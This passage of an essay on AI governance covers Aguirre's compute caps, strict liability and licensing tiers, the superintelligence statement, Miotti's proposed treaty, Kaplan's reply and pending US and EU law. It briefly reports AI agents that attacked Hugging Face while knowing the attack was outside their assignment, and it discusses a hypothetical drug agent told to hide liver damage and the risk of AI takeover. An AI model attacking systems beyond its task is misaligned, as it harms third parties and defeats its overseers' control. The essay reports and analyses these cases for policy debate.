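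Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment doesn't have to increase misuse, because an AI with good values of its own could refuse to help a dictator. But they argue that many current alignment techniques, and likely improvements to them, probably make catastrophic misuse more likely. A model that follows instructions more accurately is more useful to a chemist developing a medicine, but also to one developing a poison. They recommend models that are harder to manipulate, technical controls that don't rely on a model's goals and, above all, good governance.

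An AI that refuses bad orders can still be corrigible, because refusing to do something is different from resisting correction. The drug agent could refuse to hide the liver damage but let the company switch it off. The company could then replace it with an agent that didn't refuse, and only someone with authority over the company, such as a regulator or a court, could prevent that.

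## Rules that would allow tools and stop general agents

A regulator or court could act against the drug company only if a law covered its agent. A law that just said to allow tools and stop agents would be too vague, since the same language model can be either. Aguirre has tried to base a rule on his three properties of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would limit computation to prevent superintelligence, and use liability and licensing to control the agents below that limit.

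### Caps on computation

Aguirre would ban any AI system that took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train, or that performs more than 10²⁰ operations a second in use. Computers running at the speed limit would reach the training limit in about 116 days. When he proposed these figures in March 2025, no company had used that much computation to train a model. Developers would also have to report every model above 10²⁵ operations in training or 10¹⁸ a second in use. He estimates that 10¹⁸ operations a second takes about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the speed limit would allow about 100,000 chips.

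A model's total would include the computation behind any AI-written text it learned from. Suppose a company trains two models with 6 × 10²⁶ operations each, then uses their answers to train a small third one. The first two are each under the cap, but the third model's total includes both of theirs and exceeds it. Aguirre counts the computation used to run AI the same way, by including every calculation that could have affected an output. The agents that attacked Hugging Face read one another's posts on a message board, so they would have counted largely as one system, provided that whoever did the counting knew about the board.

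Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips. A large cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, to keep computing. A chip's location could also be checked by timing its reply to a message. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres away. Governments would need only a few companies to cooperate, because so few design and manufacture these chips. Aguirre wants the United States to start by asking companies to stop larger training runs, then negotiate with China and others to set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

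### Liability and safe harbours

Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for systems below the caps that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An injured patient would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. She could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible, such as the model's developer or the firm that built the loop around it, and the companies would have to settle their shares among themselves.

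Suppose a developer expects to earn $2 billion from an agent that will do $5 billion of harm. If the victims can prove carelessness in only a fifth of cases, the developer expects to pay $1 billion and releases the agent. Under strict liability, the victims don't have to prove carelessness, so the developer expects to pay all $5 billion and doesn't release it.

Liability stops working when the harm is more than the company could pay, and nobody could sue after a takeover. Aguirre would therefore hold executives personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and let judges order a dangerous project to stop. He accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale disasters in the long run, but it can be introduced faster than new regulation. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force.

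A developer could claim a safe harbour and return to ordinary liability by convincing an agency or approved auditor that its system was weak (below expert level at its intended tasks), narrow (limited to a small, fixed range of tasks) or passive (barely able to act or do complex tasks without people, even after modest changes). A system with guaranteed safety and controllability would also qualify.

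Any system that used less computation than some threshold, set at no more than a tenth of the caps, would also qualify, and its developer would only have to supply credible estimates. This could become a large loophole, because an autonomous, general and expert agent would qualify if its developer had trained it with little enough computation.

Licensing would eventually replace much of this. Aguirre proposes five tiers:

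| The system is strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | No requirements | Depends on risk and use |
| Two | Registration | Approved evidence that major harm is unlikely, and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, proof of control, and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
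| Any, if it exceeds either cap | Banned | Banned |

He makes an exception for especially dangerous uses. An expert virology system should "probably go in a higher tier", even if it is narrow and passive. The three properties measure how likely a system is to cause trouble by itself, so a rule based only on them would hardly restrict a tool that could help someone make a weapon, such as Evo, the model that designed working viruses.

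### Five systems under the rule

Aguirre gives examples of each property. AlphaFold is strong in intelligence but not generality, GPT-4 is strong in generality but not the other two, and image classifiers lack autonomy. Applied to five kinds of system, his definitions give roughly these results:

| | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Strong properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Weak | Weak | Strong | One |
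| Mammogram reader | Weak | Weak | Depends on its accuracy | None or one |
| Chatbot without tools | Disputable | Strong | Strong | Two or three |
| Coding agent | Strong | Disputable | Strong | Two or three |
| General research agent | Strong | Strong | Strong if it matches experts | Two or three |

The protein predictor and the mammogram reader are easy to classify as narrow. Each does one job and leaves the next step to people, so a regulator would not have to judge how intelligent it is. A hospital could make the mammogram reader more autonomous by letting it clear women without a radiologist's review, but it would still only be able to read mammograms.

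The research agent is also fairly easy to classify. It clearly acts over many steps and in many fields, so its classification depends only on whether it matches human experts. A company that had told investors its agent did the work of a senior scientist would have difficulty denying this to the regulator.

The chatbot is harder to classify, because Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if it "can easily be made to perform" tasks with many steps. Calling GPT-4 passive was reasonable, because it made a poor agent even when someone ran it in a loop. A 2026 model run in the same loop may be a competent agent. Read literally, the rule puts any very capable chatbot in the tier for agents, even if it only answers questions.

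A regulator could instead classify the service the company sells. The chatbot would then have two strong properties if the company kept the model on its own computers and blocked automated questioning, and three if the company published the model. This reading seems more workable, but the licence would have to depend on how people access the model, and the company would need a new licence before changing that.

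The dispute over the coding agent would be about whether it is general. Its developer could say that it only writes software, but Aguirre's definition of generality includes doing tasks that nobody specifically trained the system for, such as writing and running a program that books laboratory tests. A regulator could settle the question by giving the agent a few tasks like this. To keep the "narrow" label, the developer might have to cut the agent off from the internet and limit which programs it could run. The agent could still fix a bug, but many customers would want it to do more.

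### How efficiency weakens a cap

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation. Aguirre cites research showing that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same happened with general-purpose models, a system that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 4 × 10²⁶ next year and about 10²⁵ in five years. A cap that stayed at 10²⁷ would then allow systems far more capable than the ones it was meant to stop. At the same rate, today's largest legal system would fit within a tenth of the cap in two and a half years, and might then qualify for the safe harbour for small systems.

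Regulators could lower the cap each year, as Aguirre suggests, but the cap would start to cover systems people already use. A cap of 10²⁵ operations would make it illegal to train GPT-4 again the way OpenAI did, if outside estimates of its training are right. As hardware gets cheaper, regulators would also have to watch smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps single chips. Aguirre expects computation limits to gain time, and thinks rules based on risk or capability may have to replace them.

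A cap on computation also doesn't distinguish tools from agents of the same size. AlphaFold stays below the cap only because its training took so little computation. Bengio's Scientist AI would have no goals, but he wants it to be at least as capable as the agents it checks, which could put it over the cap.

### The statement and the treaty

The best-known call for a ban also defines what it would prohibit by capability. The Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. An introductory paragraph says that AI tools may bring great health and prosperity.

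*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio, Russell and five Nobel laureates among the early signatories. Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice also signed. More than 70,000 people have signed the statement. In a poll of Americans that the institute released with the statement, 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

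Russell said that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Because the conditions could be met, Bengio could sign and still work on Scientist AI, hoping it might one day persuade other scientists. But the signatories don't specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, and an AI company and its critics would probably give different answers.

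Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence by treaty. His 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, relied mainly on that cap. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), published in the magazine Persuasion, he argues that superintelligent systems would be agents pursuing their own objectives, not tools that people could use. Under the treaty he proposes there, countries would ban the development of these systems at home and use sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation against anyone who tried to develop them elsewhere.

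Miotti thinks inspectors could enforce such rules because building advanced AI is a large industrial process. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the best chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The data centres use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. He warns that better algorithms and chips could make the necessary resources too small to monitor within a few years.

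Miotti cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent and points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Other countries could tolerate this because they could deter these governments from using the weapons. If Miotti is right that a superintelligence would act without human control, a single successful violation could be enough to cause disaster.

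### A reply about vaccines

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course at Stanford on AI's social and economic impact, answered Miotti a month later in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion. He accepts that someone could use AI to design a deadly virus. But he argues that the same AI could quickly develop a vaccine, perhaps one that works against every such virus, and that a ban would prevent both. He makes the same argument about asteroids, climate change and famine.

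He also thinks that nobody could enforce a ban on superintelligence alone, because no test distinguishes it from today's AI, or research on one from research on the other. Governments would have to stop all research on both and withdraw the leading models. Satellites wouldn't help much, since a data centre might be streaming films or processing Amazon orders. Scher (2025), who also supports a treaty, acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI from dangerous AI.

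The vaccine argument is strong against a ban on all advanced AI, the only kind of ban Kaplan thinks could work, but weaker against Aguirre's rule. A model that only designed vaccines would be narrow. Its knowledge of viruses might put it in a higher tier, but its developer could still release it with approval. Under that rule, people would lose any vaccines that only a banned system could design, and nobody knows whether there would be any.

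Kaplan is right that a satellite can't detect what a computer is calculating. Chips that report their own use would help, though it would be easier to learn from them how much computation a company was doing than what it was for. As for the missing test, laws often draw somewhat arbitrary lines, such as speed limits, but it is hard to find a line that will still match the danger as the technology changes.

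He is less convincing when he says that computers have no goals beyond their instructions. Just after news of the Hugging Face attack broke, he claimed that the model "finished its assigned task and dutifully reported its results". METR later investigated and found that the agents often knew the attack was not part of their assignment.

### What governments have adopted

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had banned superintelligence or adopted a rule like Aguirre's. The most ambitious American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department wrote safety rules. The pause would also stop companies from fine-tuning those models, according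 to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That could cover a chatbot that only answers questions. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons, so a narrow biology model might be illegal too. Casar says that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs, but the pause would spare AlphaFold because it is small rather than because it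 is a tool.

An earlier bill by Senator Josh Hawley comes closer to distinguishing tools from general agents, because its definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation, according to Congress Docket. The bill would require developers to submit their most powerful models to federal testing and would fine those who refuse at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The Senate sent it to a committee in September 2025, and it has not become law.

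Sanders plans to revive his own bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which should help the bill, but President Trump opposes such controls and could veto it. His Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licences for new models. Miotti reports that the administration did use export controls in 2026 to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, which led the company to disable them for everyone. The concern was the models' skill at hacking, which is dangerous whether a person or an agent uses it.

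Europe's AI Act mostly sorts AI by use and by the risk to people, and Aguirre criticises it for not treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk. The Act does impose extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, and it presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Officials can add other models based on criteria that include autonomy and access to tools, but the Act has no separate category for agents. California's 2025 law on advanced models covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether they only answer questions or act on their own.

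In some narrower areas, the law already depends on whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, when an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally not to blame for how it drives. European data-protection law restricts important decisions about people that a machine makes alone. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

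The same reasoning could apply to the drug company. If its directors approved whatever the system recommended, a court could treat the system as the decision-maker, even if its developer sold it as a tool. But the court would have to look at how the company used the system, which a regulator could not fully know when the developer applied for a licence.
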